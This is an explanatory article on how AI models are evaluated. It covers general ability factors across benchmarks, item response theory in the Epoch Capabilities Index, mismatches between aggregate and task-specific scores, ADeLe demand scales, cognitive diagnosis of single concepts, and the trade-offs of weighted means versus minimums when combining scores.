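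Other studies give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation between 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the share is almost 70%. Krakauer found that the share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among later models, from the period when developers began training models specifically for reasoning. But the later group has only four models, and the share is still high in Zhu's newer and much larger sample.

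Part of the factor reflects progress over time. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so benchmark scores correlate in any sample that includes both. When Zhu removed the trend linked to release dates, the factor's share on a related measure fell from 75% to 60%, though the size of that drop is very uncertain.

Even when there is a strong general factor, the best models can have gaps, because the factor describes only how models differ and a concept they all lack doesn't set them apart. The ADeLe Team, researchers who favour a different method, point out that an ability won't show up as a factor if nearly every model has it or nearly all lack it. Several leading Go programs had trouble with rings of stones, so correlating their results would probably not have revealed the flaw.

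### Tracking progress with one number

Because benchmark scores rise and fall together, researchers can place models from different years on one scale even if they took different tests. A model from 2023 would score close to zero on the hardest tests of 2026, and a model from 2026 would get nearly everything right on the tests of 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, links the two through intermediate models that took some tests from both periods. The paper behind the index combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models.

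The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a standard version, a model with ability C has an expected score of

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the Elo formula with a benchmark as the opponent, except that each benchmark has its own steepness. It also shares Elo's assumption that one number per model is enough.

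In a data insight from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI (November 2026) then reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous one. At the earlier pace, a five-point gain would have taken about four months. This comparison is useful for tracking the speed of AI progress, whatever gaps the model has.

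The ADeLe Team object that the scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added, and that a single dimension explains and predicts less than several would. These are good objections to using the index to judge whether a model can do a particular job, but they matter less for tracking overall progress.

### When a good average predicts badly

A company that wants a model to search its files and query its databases needs a narrower prediction. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, introduced the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI) to test models on routine business tasks like these. KAMI has 19 types of question, each with 30 randomly generated versions, and most models took the whole test eight times.

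Roig compared the results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten benchmarks. The table shows five of the 24 models that had both scores.

| Model | Intelligence Index | KAMI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct 2507 | 45 | 88% |
| Qwen3 32B (with reasoning) | 39 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 (estimate) | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 11% |

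The Intelligence Index and KAMI rank the same models best and worst but rank some of the others very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku came second to last on the Intelligence Index and second on KAMI. Across all 24 models, the rank correlation between the published scores is about 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order.

Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B. Without them, the correlation would be about 0.86. But a company choosing a model in 2025 couldn't have known which two to leave out. Roig works for Kamiwaza, the company behind the test. Nearly all the models were open ones that are now old, so the mismatch may be smaller or larger today.

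KAMI's own totals can mislead in the same way. Qwen3 14B scored 59% without reasoning, but it answered four types of question correctly in all 240 attempts and four others incorrectly in all 240. One of the types it always failed asks for the words at two positions in a text file. A model can find them with a short program, but Roig saw models fail whenever they tried to count the words themselves. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 14B got 43% of these questions right, so it probably wasn't missing a concept. A company would still want to know about failures this consistent before relying on the model.

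Benchmark makers often provide little evidence of what their totals measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity (the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure), and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never checked, but then its users can't tell whether it is.

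One of Bean and colleagues' examples is the AIME, an American maths competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses these problems can't show how well a model handles larger numbers, where models make more mistakes. Bean and colleagues also recommend that benchmarks measure each part of an ability separately when it has several parts, as it did in 61.2% of the papers.

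### Rating the questions as well as the models

The ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") method describes questions and models on the same scales. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person.

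The scale for length separates long tasks from tasks that need more skill. Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes an exercise with ten simple sums that counts as correct only if every answer is right. A model is much more likely to fail this exercise than a single sum, even though it requires no more quantitative reasoning. A test that ignored length would underestimate the model's ability to reason about numbers.

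GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five people. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale.

One model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It solved 90.5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, where a typical problem requires a level of 2. It solved 13.3% of the hard version of OlymMATH, where problems require a level of around 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so whether this model "can reason" depends on how much reasoning the task requires.

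The ratings also help to predict success on individual questions. When a question that a model got right was paired with one that it got wrong, Zhou and colleagues' predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for unfamiliar tasks and 75% for entirely unfamiliar benchmarks. These figures are AUROC scores, not the percentage of predictions that were correct. The model's average score alone would get 50%, the same as guessing, because it implies the same chance of success on every question.

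These 18 scales are much broader than a concept. A model could rate highly on quantitative reasoning without understanding that an item in two groups counts only once in the total. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test has very few good questions at level 5 or above. It needs more of them now, because the leading models of 2026 are far ahead of the ones they tested, which included GPT-4o and o1.

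### Mapping questions to concepts

Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, can assess competence in single concepts. An evaluator lists the concepts needed to answer each question, then calculates which combination of mastered concepts best explains a system's answers.

Suppose two systems take a six-question test that involves carrying and negative numbers.

| Question | Needs carrying | Needs negative numbers | System A | System B |
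|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 38 | Yes | No | Right | Wrong |
| 56 + 27 | Yes | No | Right | Wrong |
| 2 − 7 | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| −3 − 4 | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| −47 − 38 | Yes | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| 23 + 14 | No | No | Right | Right |

Systems A and B both score 50%, but A seems to lack the concept of negative numbers and B seems to lack the concept of carrying, so a teacher would give them different exercises.

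The pattern could also be due to chance, so a common version of the method allows for slips and lucky guesses. Suppose a system with every concept that a question needs still gets it wrong 5% of the time, and a system that lacks one gets it right 10% of the time. System A could then have any of four combinations of concepts, and the probability of its six answers under each is:

- carrying only: 0.95³ × 0.9³ = 0.625
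- neither: 0.95 × 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.007
- both: 0.95³ × 0.05³ = 0.0001
- negative numbers only: 0.95 × 0.1² × 0.05² × 0.9 = 0.00002

If all four combinations were equally likely before the test, there is now a 99% chance that system A has carrying but not negative numbers.

Six questions are enough here because there are only two concepts. Each extra concept doubles the number of combinations the evaluator has to tell apart, so 20 concepts give more than a million combinations and require many more questions. The list of concepts also has to be right, because an evaluator whose list left out large rings would have attributed KataGo's losses to something else.

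In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose a profile of five scores for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The profile covers, among other things, how well an agent uses its memory and tools and whether it monitors its own progress. They expect agents with the same success rate and different profiles to fail in different situations, but they haven't tested this.

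### Publishing every answer

Item-level data, a record of the result on each question, lets outsiders look for gaps that a benchmark's makers didn't think of. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare publishing only a total to reporting an exam average without the evidence needed to check whether the exam's questions work.

Average scores on the knowledge test MMLU have risen for years, but the averages alone can't show whether the models improved or the questions leaked into their training data. Jiang and colleagues used 66 models' answers to 567 MMLU questions to study how difficult each question was and how well it separated strong models from weak ones. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones do, the answer key may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues have started a public collection of item-level data, called OpenEval, to make this kind of analysis easier.

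Someone who suspected that models mishandle overlapping groups could use such data to compare results on the relevant questions with results on similar ones, without paying to run any models. A total score is rarely detailed enough for this comparison.

A benchmark's makers can keep the questions private, so that developers don't train on them, and still publish the result for each question with a label for the concepts the question requires. Outsiders would have to trust the labels, but they would learn far more than from a total score.

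### When one part is essential

People choosing a system often want a single rating, so someone has to decide how to combine its parts. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) proposed a score for artificial general intelligence that gives 10% weight to each of ten domains, including reasoning, mathematics and the ability to store long-term memories.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a minor strength make up for a basic gap. A system that scores 90% on processing speed and 0% on storing memories still gets 9 points for its speed. Reynolds argues that storing memories matters more, because a system can learn from experience if it is slow but not if it retains nothing. Reynolds suggests publishing, beside the equally weighted score, one that weights each domain by how central it is to intelligence, with the weights based mainly on studies of people.

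But new weights don't solve the problem. Reynolds's example weights give reasoning 14%, storing memories 7% and speed 6%. Suppose a system gets full marks in every domain except storing memories, where it scores zero.

| How the parts are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 90% |
| Mean with Reynolds's example weights | 93% |
| Minimum | 0% |
| Required pass of 50% on storing memories | Fail |

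Reynolds's weights would penalise this system less than equal weights do, even though its inability to store memories prompted the objection. Any weighted mean lets strengths compensate for a gap to some extent, whereas a minimum or a required pass does not. Reynolds also proposes a separate test of whether a system remembers what it learned in earlier sessions, which would expose the gap directly.

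Which parts are essential depends on the job. A program that translates single documents may not need long-term memory, but a personal assistant meant to learn its user's habits does. Driving examiners already use required passes, since they will fail a candidate for one dangerous mistake however well the rest of the test goes. A driverless car should likewise have to stop for school buses, even if its overall crash rate is low.

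Minimums are much noisier than means. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions divided equally among ten concepts, and a system has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly. Its mean score will usually be within two points of 90%. Its lowest score on any concept will average about 85%, because chance alone will push some of the ten scores below 90%.

The minimum also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the concepts. If the same 1,000 questions cover 50 concepts with 20 questions each, the lowest score will average about 73%, so the system will appear to have a weak spot even though it is no worse. If the concepts are too broad, a good score for "arithmetic" can hide a complete failure at carrying.

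Choosing a few essential concepts in advance and testing each one thoroughly is therefore better than taking the lowest of all the scores. Thorough testing requires many test cases. By the rule of three, showing that a system gets at least 99% of cases right on each of ten concepts takes about 300 independent cases per concept without a failure, or 3,000 in total.
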